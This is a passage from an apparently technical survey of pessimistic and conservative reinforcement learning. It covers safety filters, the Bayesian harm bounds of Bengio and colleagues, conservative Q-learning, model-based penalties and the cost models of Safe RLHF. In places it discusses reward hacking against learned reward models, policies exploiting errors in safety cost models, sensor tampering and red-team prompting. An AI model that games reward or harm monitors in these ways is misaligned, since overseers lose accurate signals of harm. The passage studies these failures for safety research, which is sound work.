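A bound can also fail because none of the models under consideration is correct. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily up to a dose of 5 mg and falls after that, but the records stop at 4 mg and the developer fits a straight line. The line matches the records, and its margin of error shrinks as more patients are added. Eventually even the lower bound for 10 mg is above the benefit of any recorded dose, so a developer who picks the dose with the highest lower bound picks 10 mg. More data from the same range make this error worse, because they increase confidence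 in the line without showing that it is wrong above 5 mg.

Reinforcement learning is especially demanding in this respect. Jiang and Xie point out that a class of functions may contain the correct value function and still not be enough for learning it. The algorithm fits its value estimates to targets it computes from its own earlier estimates, so theorists often also assume completeness, which means that if the algorithm starts from any function in the class and computes the values one step earlier, the result is also in the class.

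*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows what happens when these assumptions hold only approximately. Its method keeps all the value functions in a class that are nearly consistent with the data from one step to the next, then rates each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it at the start of the task. This is less cautious than subtracting a penalty at every state, and it bounds how far the chosen policy can fall short of any policy that the data cover. If the class only approximates the functions it should contain, this bound includes an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data. Choosing which functions to keep also requires knowing how good the approximation is. A developer who overrates the class may exclude the function closest to the truth, and the lower bounds can then be too high.

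When an algorithm infers rewards from people's choices, its penalties have to cover mistakes about what people want as well as about what actions do. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) constructs such a penalty and proves that the loss still shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, but this result also depends on assumptions about how people choose.

### Is pessimism the best rule?

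Jin and colleagues conclude that pessimism is "not only provably efficient but also minimax optimal". To show minimax optimality, they prove that, in the linear setting, no algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee than pessimistic value iteration.

Xiao and colleagues dispute how strongly this supports pessimism. They study rules that score each arm by its average reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of times that arm was tried, and pick the arm with the highest score. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy (it picks the best average), and a positive α makes it optimistic. When the number of trials of each arm is fixed, any of these rules with α not too far from zero has nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss. That loss depends mainly on the arm with the fewest trials, and no rule can do much to make up for the missing data.

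The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well if the data contain many trials of at least one good arm, while optimism does well if there are many trials of every bad arm and few of the good ones, because it then picks a rarely tried arm that happens to be good. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every problem.

They do find reasons to prefer pessimism. It is rare for all the bad arms to be tested and all the good ones missed. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, are tested thoroughly and the rest only once, pessimism has a smaller upper bound on its loss than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. In simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules quickly approached 100% as the number of arms grew. Pessimism is also nearly optimal when the loss on each problem is judged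 relative to how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value, while the greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly by that standard.

Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, consider the debate unsettled. Their algorithm, which slightly underestimates rewards, has a stronger guarantee against policies that the data cover well. The standard algorithm's guarantee depends on the least-tried action, even when the comparison policy never takes it.

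A developer who has a trustworthy prior and cares about average results has little reason to be pessimistic. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, greedily choosing the action with the highest expected reward given the prior and the data has the smallest average loss of any rule. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is a greedy choice of this kind.

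Much of the disagreement is about what to minimize. The greedy rule is best for average loss under a correct prior, while many rules tie for worst-case loss. For safety, developers usually want to know what result they can count on, and the option with the highest lower bound has, by definition, the highest guaranteed value. This is true however the minimax debate is resolved, but only if the bound is valid.

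### Taking the worst plausible hypothesis about harm

The same idea can protect against harms that nobody has specified in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them as it learns. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

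"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, such as a toxic leak, there is a possible model that matches the real world exactly until the leak and predicts zero reward forever afterward. Until a leak occurs, this model fits the data as well as the true one, so no evidence can make it less probable relative to the true one. If the agent is pessimistic enough (β is high enough) to keep considering this model, every plan that causes a leak has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan, or asks a mentor to choose if it has no other plan.

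The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the model that predicts zero reward after it. If w is one in 100,000, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. An agent with that β must consider extremely far-fetched models, including many in which harmless new actions lead to disaster.

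The mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe, keeps pessimism from paralysing the agent. The agent also asks for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls toward zero. But they give no limit on how long this takes, and computing the agent's beliefs is infeasible except in very simple cases. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the models, and it doesn't cover harms that have already happened or that the mentor causes.

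Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to bound the probability that an action causes harm, so that a filter can reject actions whose bound exceeds a threshold. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee acts only when even its most worried member thinks the risk is low enough, the risk is low enough. The bound excludes theories that the data have made too implausible compared with the others.

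Their simplest bound applies when observations are independent and come from a fixed source. It uses the theory with the highest product of its current probability and the probability of harm it predicts. After enough data, that theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and data from an agent whose choices determine what it observes doesn't meet the bound's conditions.

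A second bound drops the independence assumption but can be extremely loose. It divides the highest such product by δ times the initial probability of the true theory, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. If δ is 5% and the true theory began with a probability of 1%, this multiplies the product by 2,000. A theory that has a current probability of 0.1% and predicts harm with certainty gives a bound of 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

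The third bound ranks theories by their current probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest estimate of harm in the set is then a valid bound for every action at every time, so an agent can search through any number of actions for one that passes the filter without weakening the guarantee.

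Bengio and colleagues tested the filters in a simulated game with ten arms, in which a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards. All 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the arm exploded and the game ended, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous.

With α near zero, the filter rejected almost every action, and the agent seldom exploded but earned little. With α near one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the harm estimates of all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem covers only very small values of α. For a 5% chance of failure in this game, α must be below about 0.00005, so the settings that left the agent reasonably free to act had no guarantee.

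At larger values of α, the filter still overestimated the probability of harm for most actions, more often than the theory requires. But it usually underestimated that probability for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. The good overall figure came from the less dangerous actions, so this is another bound that holds in most cases but fails where it matters. Even when the limit on each action is correct, risk builds up over many actions. A 10% risk of an explosion at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one.

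The approach also depends on how the system learns about harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when a sensor records it. The two fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the sensor. With a small enough α, the filter keeps both theories and can treat tampering as harmful before it first happens. After tampering, the recorded data fit the sensor theory better, and the filter may discard the correct one.

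All these bounds require exact probabilities for the theories, which a practical system would have to approximate with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to make sure the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

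## Conservative offline reinforcement learning in practice

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Pessimism protects such a policy only if its lower bounds are valid, and nobody knows how to compute guaranteed bounds for a large neural network. Practical methods therefore approximate these bounds. Some lower the value estimates directly, while others learn a model of the environment and penalize the policy for relying on the model where it may be wrong.

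### Why a fixed dataset leads to overestimates

Most of these methods learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, with rewards discounted by a factor γ, slightly below one, for each step of delay. Each record in the data contains a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. The data may not include that action, in which case the network extrapolates Q(s′, a′) from other actions.

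Because the policy favours actions with high estimates, it tends to pick those whose extrapolated values are too high, and the error then enters the targets. If an unrecorded action has a true value of 10 but the network estimates 20, then with γ = 0.99 the target for the previous step is 9.9 too high, and the target for the step before that is about 9.8 too high. Raising the estimate for a recorded action can also raise the estimates for similar unrecorded ones, which raises the targets again, and an offline learner can't correct these estimates by trying the actions.

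Kumar and colleagues measured this overestimation on recorded data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A common precaution is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest of their estimates. With two networks, the estimates were still too high by 3.7 million to 26 trillion, depending on the dataset, and with 20 networks they were too high by 2,470 to 885,000. Even the lowest estimate can be too high because all the networks extrapolate from the same data and can overestimate the same action.

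### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning changes what the Q-network is trained to minimize. The simpler form of the loss is:

α · (average of Q over actions drawn from μ) + ½ · (average of (Q − target)² over the data)

The first term lowers Q for actions drawn from a distribution μ, which normally resembles the current policy, and α sets how strongly. The second is the ordinary term that fits Q to the targets.

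If the program stores a separate estimate for each state and action, we can find the minimum by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. This gives Q = target − α·μ/b, where b is the fraction of the data in a given state that contains a given action. The loss therefore lowers estimates most for actions that the policy chooses much more often than they appear in the data. For example, suppose action A makes up 90% of the data in some state and action B 10%, while the policy chooses each half the time. With α = 1 and μ equal to the policy, A's estimate is 0.56 below its target and B's is 5 below.

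This version gives the pointwise bound described earlier, in which every action's estimate is below its true value. The targets come from limited data and may be too high by chance, so α must be large enough for the reduction to exceed that sampling error. With more data, α can be smaller.

The version that Kumar and colleagues prefer subtracts a further term, α times the average of Q over the recorded actions. The solution becomes Q = target − α(μ/b − 1). In the example, B's estimate falls by 4, but A's rises by 0.44. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is 1.78 below the target, compared with 2.78 for the pointwise version. For any policy, this average is never above the target when μ equals the policy. This version gives a tighter bound on the policy's value but overrates some individual actions.

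That limitation matters once something optimizes the policy. If the policy in the example switched to choosing A every time, its estimated value would be 0.44 too high until the Q-network was retrained, after which A's estimate would be 0.11 below the target. The proof that the bound still holds after policy updates therefore requires the policy to change slowly, and Kumar and colleagues train the policy with a much smaller learning rate than the Q-function. The bound also has no margin for sampling error if the policy exactly matches the data, because the two added terms cancel.

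In practice, the method replaces the average over μ with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum, instead of fixing μ in advance. This mostly lowers the estimates that are currently highest. They belong to the actions the policy is about to favour, so the correction shifts as the policy is optimized. Kumar and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to maximizing reward in the recorded data minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the behaviour in the data. Unlike a fixed margin, this margin therefore increases with optimization pressure.

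The table shows the estimated value minus the true value on the three Hopper datasets, so a negative number means the estimate was conservative. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to recorded actions without lowering their values.

| Dataset | Conservative Q-Learning | Pointwise version | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
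| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

The results agree with the theory, since both conservative versions underestimate and the pointwise one underestimates more. But they are averages over states for one simulated robot, so they can't rule out overestimates for particular actions. The proofs cover tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. They also cover only states in the data, and a policy can reach other states when it acts.

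Low estimates can also limit performance. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) aims to reduce the excess pessimism by computing targets from several recorded steps at a time instead of one, which moves the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour that produced the data. The paper reports consistently better results than single-step methods on D4RL, the benchmark collection that includes the Hopper datasets.

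### Penalizing an uncertain model

A second family of methods uses the data to train a model that predicts the next state and reward, then trains the policy on the model's predictions. This lets the policy learn about states that the data don't contain, but it can also find cases where the model wrongly predicts high rewards.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every predicted reward:

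r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The argument for this formula has three steps:

- The policy's return in the model differs from its real return by γ times a sum over the steps it takes in the model. Each term of the sum is the difference between the average value of the next state in the model and in reality.
- If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The difference at each step is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event.
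- If u is at least as large as this distance for every state and action, and λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalties cover the whole difference. The return in the penalized model is then no higher than the real return, for any policy.

Such a bound holds however hard an optimizer searches, but the penalties it requires are very large. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.99, nearly the largest possible reward for a step. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that MOPO gives no specific penalty that is provably correct, and estimates that a correct one would need to be about as large as the highest total value a policy can achieve.

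In their experiments, Yu and colleagues train several models that each predict a range of outcomes, and set u to the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and leave λ for the user to choose. They advise a larger λ if u underestimates the true error, but a user may not be able to tell this from the recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, describes the penalty in such methods as typically measuring only uncertainty caused by a lack of data. The standard deviation in MOPO also includes ordinary randomness, so the method penalizes unpredictable outcomes even when the models understand them well. It also applies little penalty when the models are confident but wrong.

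The evidence on how well u tracks the model's error is indirect. Yu and colleagues compared the returns of policies trained with different penalties, including one equal to the model's true error, which they could compute in simulation. One task rewarded a simulated robot called HalfCheetah for running and used mixed data from an earlier policy's training. The other task rewarded jumping, but its data came from running.

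| Penalty | Running | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 4,017 ± 144 |
| Disagreement between models | 6,449 ± 115 | 3,577 ± 461 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | 3,819 ± 136 |

Adding a penalty greatly improved performance in the jumping task, where the policy had to leave the recorded behaviour. Penalizing the model's true error worked about as well as the learned penalty there, but gave a 9% higher return in the running task. The learned penalty is therefore useful, but these results don't show that it exceeds the model's error everywhere, which the bound requires. The method also failed on tasks too far from the data. Trained on recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, it learned to run at angles of 30 and 45 degrees but not at 60 or 90.

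A penalty can also steer the policy away from good behaviour in the data. On Hopper data that included expert runs, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Plain imitation of the data scored 112, and the same model-based method without a penalty scored 56. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance when the data include it.

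*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp boundary instead of a gradual penalty. It calls a state–action pair known if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within a set distance of the truth. Any other pair sends the policy to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step brings a large negative reward. One risky step therefore ends the useful part of a simulated run, whereas under MOPO the policy can incur penalties for a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

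MOReL's lower bound is approximate, because the model can be slightly wrong even in the known region. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the return in the pessimistic model can exceed the real return by up to 2γα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the starting state. With γ = 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. The first term is then 19.8 if α = 0.001, but 198 if α = 0.01, which makes the bound almost meaningless.

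Nobody can check the distance α without knowing the real environment. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the implementation instead trains several models and labels a state-action pair unknown when their predictions differ by more than a threshold. If all the models make the same mistake, the pair counts as known.

Researchers still use this construction. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method amounts to planning in a pessimistic model of this kind, except that a run ends with zero reward when it leaves the known region. This is cautious if rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative, a policy might improve its score by leaving the known region to avoid further losses.

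Some of the same researchers later came to doubt uncertainty estimates. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues call them "difficult and unreliable" for complex models such as deep networks. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, reach a similar judgment from a survey of earlier work. They propose a method that has a proven guarantee and uses no uncertainty estimates. It learns how often a policy would visit each part of the data, limits how far those frequencies can depart from the recorded ones, and adds a penalty to keep them consistent with what the policy would actually do.

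### Upper bounds on cost

A low estimate of reward protects against harm only if the reward function counts the harm. Many safety problems instead assign each action a separate cost, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose average total cost stays within a limit d. A second Q-function, called the cost critic, is learned to estimate future cost. The dangerous error is now an underestimate rather than an overestimate, because the optimizer favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

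Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative safety critics reverse the sign of the term that Conservative Q-Learning adds. In the earlier example, the reversed term overstates the cost of the rarely recorded action B by 4 and understates the cost of the common action A by 0.44. The policy's average estimated cost is still too high, as intended. But if the data contain many examples of a dangerous action, the estimated cost of that action can be too low, so a filter that checks actions one at a time gives less protection than the average suggests. Their robots keep gathering experience, which can correct some of these errors, but an offline method can't collect new data.

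Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ) is an offline method that raises the predicted cost of actions unlike those in the data. When it trains the reward estimate, it counts no reward from future actions whose predicted cost is over the limit. If training has pushed an unfamiliar action's predicted cost over the limit, CPQ treats that action as unsafe, however high its estimated reward.

COptiDICE, another offline method, represents a policy by weighting the recorded state–action pairs by how often the policy would visit each. The weighted average of the recorded costs then estimates the policy's cost. For a cautious estimate, the method takes the highest cost that results from any redistribution of the data within a set KL divergence of the original. This allows for sampling error but can't reveal the cost of a dangerous state missing from the data. Both methods limit only the average cost,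 not the cost of each run.

A cost critic's predictions can be consistently too high or too low even when a system collects new data. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, estimate this error by comparing the critic's average prediction with the average cost in recent runs, then subtract the difference from the critic's predictions. They call the correction a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and lengths of time.

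A single offset can't correct errors that differ between actions. If a critic overstates cost by 5 on average but understates it by 10 for the action the policy takes most often, subtracting 5 makes it understate that action's cost by 15. The correction would also remove a margin that someone had added deliberately. An offline method can't estimate the offset this way, since it has no recent runs of the new policy.

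### When a world model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether an imperfect model can at least rank policies correctly. It calls a model exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ in reality but worse in the model. The paper proves that exploitability is nearly unavoidable. If the set of available policies contains some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities, then a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly right or doesn't rank them at all.

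The proof uses small changes to a policy. At any policy, one direction of change improves real performance fastest and another improves performance in the model fastest. Unless these directions coincide, some small change makes the policy better in the model and worse in reality, which gives a misranked pair. If they coincide throughout even a small region, the mathematical form of the value function implies that all policies rank the same in the model as in reality. The result holds even among only nearly optimal policies, so good training doesn't avoid the problem.

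The theorem concerns the existence of a misranked pair, not how much a wrong choice would cost. The paper therefore also asks when a model is safe up to a tolerance ε, meaning that no two policies exist for which reality prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions and reality over all states and actions. The model is safe in this sense whenever the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most:

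H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of one full step's reward (ε = 1) and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Planning 101 steps ahead requires δ = 0.0001, so a horizon about nine times longer requires a model a hundred times more accurate. Keeping the horizon below √(ε/δ) is a simpler rule and is always at least as strict.

The formula comes from a limit on how much a policy's value can differ between the model and reality. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, the difference can be nearly 50, half of the maximum return. The paper constructs a case that reaches the limit exactly, so no better general formula is possible. Typical cases can be much milder. In two small examples with a horizon of ten steps, the largest tolerances that the model actually broke were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with 8.79 and 8.52 from the formula.

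δ is a problem for offline learning because it measures the worst error anywhere. A model trained on recorded data may be almost entirely wrong about situations that the data don't contain, which makes δ close to 1 and the safe horizon barely longer than 1 + ε steps. Pessimistic methods try to keep the policy out of those situations so that the errors there don't matter.

A pessimistic model can misrank two policies without overestimating either, so the theorem doesn't make pessimism futile. Suppose the model's estimates for two policies are 5 and 4, while their true values are 6 and 9. Choosing the policy with the higher estimate gives the worse policy, but its true value is still at least 5. A valid lower bound therefore limits the harm even when the ranking is wrong. The results also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

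### Does offline conservatism make later training less safe?

Developers often train a policy offline, then continue training it on new samples with a learned reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that more conservatism in the offline stage leads to more reward hacking in the second stage. Its experiment makes the policy conservative by keeping it close to a reference, not by lowering value estimates as Conservative Q-Learning does.

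They trained a language model, Qwen3-14B, on preferences from AI feedback. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the model directly from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. A coefficient β controls how close the model stays to the reference policy, and they used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the proxy. The true reward was the share of correct final answers.

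To measure hacking, Sahoo and colleagues divided the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting sizes, then subtracted the true reward from the proxy reward. The cumulative damage, which is the area under this gap wherever it is positive, was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. In their explanation for the increase, a high β concentrates the policy on a narrow range of responses, the reward models disagree about those responses, and further training exploits the disagreement.

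The figures rise with β, but the evidence that β caused the rise is weak. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05. However, three results can fall into six possible orders, so they would rise in perfect order by chance one time in six, and a significance test on the ranks can't give a p-value below about 0.17. Sahoo and colleagues recommend at least three runs per setting for future benchmarks, but they report only one damage figure for each of their own settings.

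The measurements also fit the proposed explanation poorly. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, was about 0.81 to 0.82 for all three versions before the second stage. During that stage, the most conservative version gained a little entropy instead of losing it. Its responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other versions' were, although the paper's conclusion describes them as further away. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09.

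The damage measure itself is doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that the true reward has grown more than the proxy, relative to where each began, but the paper interprets it as the opposite, with the proxy overestimating performance. In the least conservative run, the gap fell to about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could produce such a number, because the formula would then divide every later accuracy by about one ten-millionth. The cumulative figure ignores negative values, so it leaves out most of the training.

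The paper's theoretical argument has its sign reversed. The paper states that entropy never rises as β increases, but the derivation in its appendix concludes that entropy never falls. The derivation's direction makes more sense, because a small β lets the policy concentrate on the few responses with the highest reward, while a large β keeps it near the reference policy, which usually has more variety.

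Finally, β also set the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy during the second stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of offline conservatism from the effect of different later training. A fair test would give every version the same second-stage penalty and repeat each run several times.

The paper's concern is still reasonable. The offline stage and the second stage optimize different measures of quality, and staying close to a reference during the offline stage doesn't guarantee that the second stage's reward models are accurate near that reference.

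## Learned cost models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

A cost model for language has to learn from people's judgements, because nothing automatically records when a chatbot's answer is harmful, the way a simulator can record when a robot falls. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) presents the version that most later work extends or criticizes.

### Separate labels for help and harm

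An ordinary reward model learns from a single judgement of which answer is better, which is awkward when one answer does more of what the user asked and the other is less harmful. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and the other starts to lay out a plan. An annotator who can pick only one has to decide how much each quality counts.

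Dai and colleagues had annotators label each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. They therefore still disagreed about a third of the time on safety, which the cost model is supposed to predict.

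### How the loss fixes the zero point

The cost model C should give harmful answers a positive score and harmless answers a negative one. For a pair in which annotators ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, the training loss is:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for answers labeled unsafe and −1 for answers labeled safe. The first term is the comparison loss also used to train reward models. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 3 to every score doesn't change it. The other two terms, the sign terms, push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero.

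Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.05 and the sign terms add 0.44. If both costs rise by 3, the comparison term is still 0.05, but the sign terms add 2.13 because the safe answer's cost is now positive.

When Dai and colleagues left out the sign terms, the cost model ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly, but the sign of its score matched the safety label for only 55.4% of answers. With the sign terms, the model from the first round of training ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly, and the sign of its score matched the label for 95.6% of answers.

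Chittepu and colleagues, who release a model only if it passes a held-out test of average cost, train their cost model on comparisons alone. Their loss does not tie a score of zero to a safe label, so an average cost below zero may not mean that the answers are acceptable. In 30 trials, their method never returned a model whose average cost was over the limit, but they used the same cost model for training, for the test and for counting failures. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated their model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 new prompts and more harmful on 29.

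### Three rounds of training and relabelling

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers about as often as harmless ones. In each round, the latest model generated three to six answers per prompt, annotators judged them, and the team trained new reward and cost models. Reinforcement learning then raised the average reward, while an adjustable Lagrange multiplier kept the average cost within its limit. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the latest model (red-teaming) and added the successful attack prompts to the prompt set.

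The new labels let each cost model learn from the kind of answers that the policy had come to give.

| Round | Red-team prompts | Pairs with two safe answers | Pairs with two unsafe answers | Cost model's accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41% | 44% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 464 | 62% | 21% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 636 | 83% | 6% | 85.9% |

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The paper gives the rates after the first and second rounds only in a chart. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the red-teaming. Because people judged the answers, the drop is good evidence that training against the cost model reduced true harm and not just the predicted cost. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from relabelling, because no comparison run trained for as long against the first cost model.

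The cost model's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points after the first round, perhaps because the policy had stopped producing the most obviously harmful answers and the remaining ones were harder to classify.

### Can comparisons push a safe answer over the limit?

By the third round, most comparisons were between two safe answers, and annotators still had to rank one as more harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that this can push a safe answer's cost above zero.

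Its example has a very safe answer with a score of −0.9 and a second safe answer that annotators rank as more harmful. A set of K answers produces N = K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K labels, so the paper counts the comparison N times and the label K times. If c is the second answer's score, the loss is:

−N·log σ(c + 0.9) − K·log σ(−c)

The loss is smallest where N/K = σ(c)·(1 + e^(c + 0.9)). At c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 1.95. With five answers, N/K is 2, so the loss is smallest at a value of c slightly above 0.1, and the cost model treats a safe answer as unsafe.

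However, Dai and colleagues published a different loss, which includes both answers' labels with each comparison, so the label counts as often as the comparison. If we replace K with N in the example, the best value of c is −0.45, regardless of the number of answers. The comparison still leaves the second answer closer to the limit than the first, but doesn't push the second answer over the limit. The example also assumes that every comparison is between the same two answers, whereas comparisons with harmful answers would lower the second answer's score.

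Another calculation in the paper gives a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model has ordered correctly. The calculation puts the safe answer in the formula's position for the more harmful one. With the answers in the right order, the loss is about 0.44.

### Sensitive words and false alarms

The paper's examples of actual errors are more convincing. Safe RLHF's cost model rated three answers unsafe that human reviewers considered safe. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 means unsafe, it gave 0.60 to an explanation of how forensic scientists detect poison and 0.72 to one about how to recognize deepfake videos. It gave 0.70 to an answer that refused to explain how to get sensitive information out of government databases and called social engineering dangerous and unethical.

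*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes these scores to sensitive words. The examples fit that explanation but don't prove it, because an answer about poison differs from an ordinary answer in more than vocabulary. A better test would be to rewrite an answer without the alarming words while keeping its meaning, and check whether the score drops.

The paper's alternative is a classifier that learns only from safe and unsafe labels, without comparisons. Its researchers fine-tuned the last six layers of a Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 examples, many of them written to contain sensitive words in a harmless context. They also trained a version on Safe RLHF's own data and compared the two cost models on 1,000 test answers:

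| Cost model | Safe answers wrongly flagged (of 466) | Unsafe answers missed (of 534) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 422 | 0 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 22 | 8 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the original results. Its figures give an accuracy of 58%, while Dai and colleagues measured 84.5% to 95.6% and found that most of their final model's answers had a cost below zero. A threshold set too low for the cost model's scores would also catch every unsafe answer and flag nearly every safe one, so the table may exaggerate how poorly the cost model distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones.

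The two teams also disagree about whether comparisons help. Dai and colleagues found that using a safety classifier's score as the cost reduced harm much less than their combined loss did. The classifiers were trained on different data, so neither result settles the question.

False alarms err on the conservative side, but they still affect what a policy learns. If the cost model penalizes the word "poison", the policy can lower its cost by avoiding the word, whether or not the answer is harmful.

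### What the certificate covers

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. Training maximizes the average reward minus λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit d, with no penalty below the limit. The paper proves that if no reward is above R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy's average cost is at most d + ε.

The argument is short. A policy that stays within the limit pays no penalty, so if rewards are never negative, its total is at least zero. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε pays a penalty of more than R, which is more than any reward can make up for, so it can't be the best. (The theorem allows negative rewards, but the proof doesn't. If rewards can be as low as −R, λ has to be twice as large.)

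The cost in this theorem is the learned cost model's score, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses. It also bounds only the average cost, and applies only to a policy that maximizes the objective exactly, which training may not find. The main experiments used λ = 20 without calculating R. With this λ, the theorem limits the excess to 0.1 only if no reward is above 2.

The cost model rated 898 of 1,000 answers from the policy trained against it as safe, but experts judged 56 of those (6.2%) unsafe. Of the 786 answers it rated safe from a Safe RLHF policy, they judged 72 (9.2%) unsafe. These figures give no sign that training exploited the cost model's errors, but they don't rule it out, because a policy that gives fewer harmful answers can have fewer among those rated safe even if the cost model misses a larger share of them.

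The researchers then trained a policy with each combination of cost model and training objective and tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the results, and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, also rated them.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (humans) | Safe and helpful (humans) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
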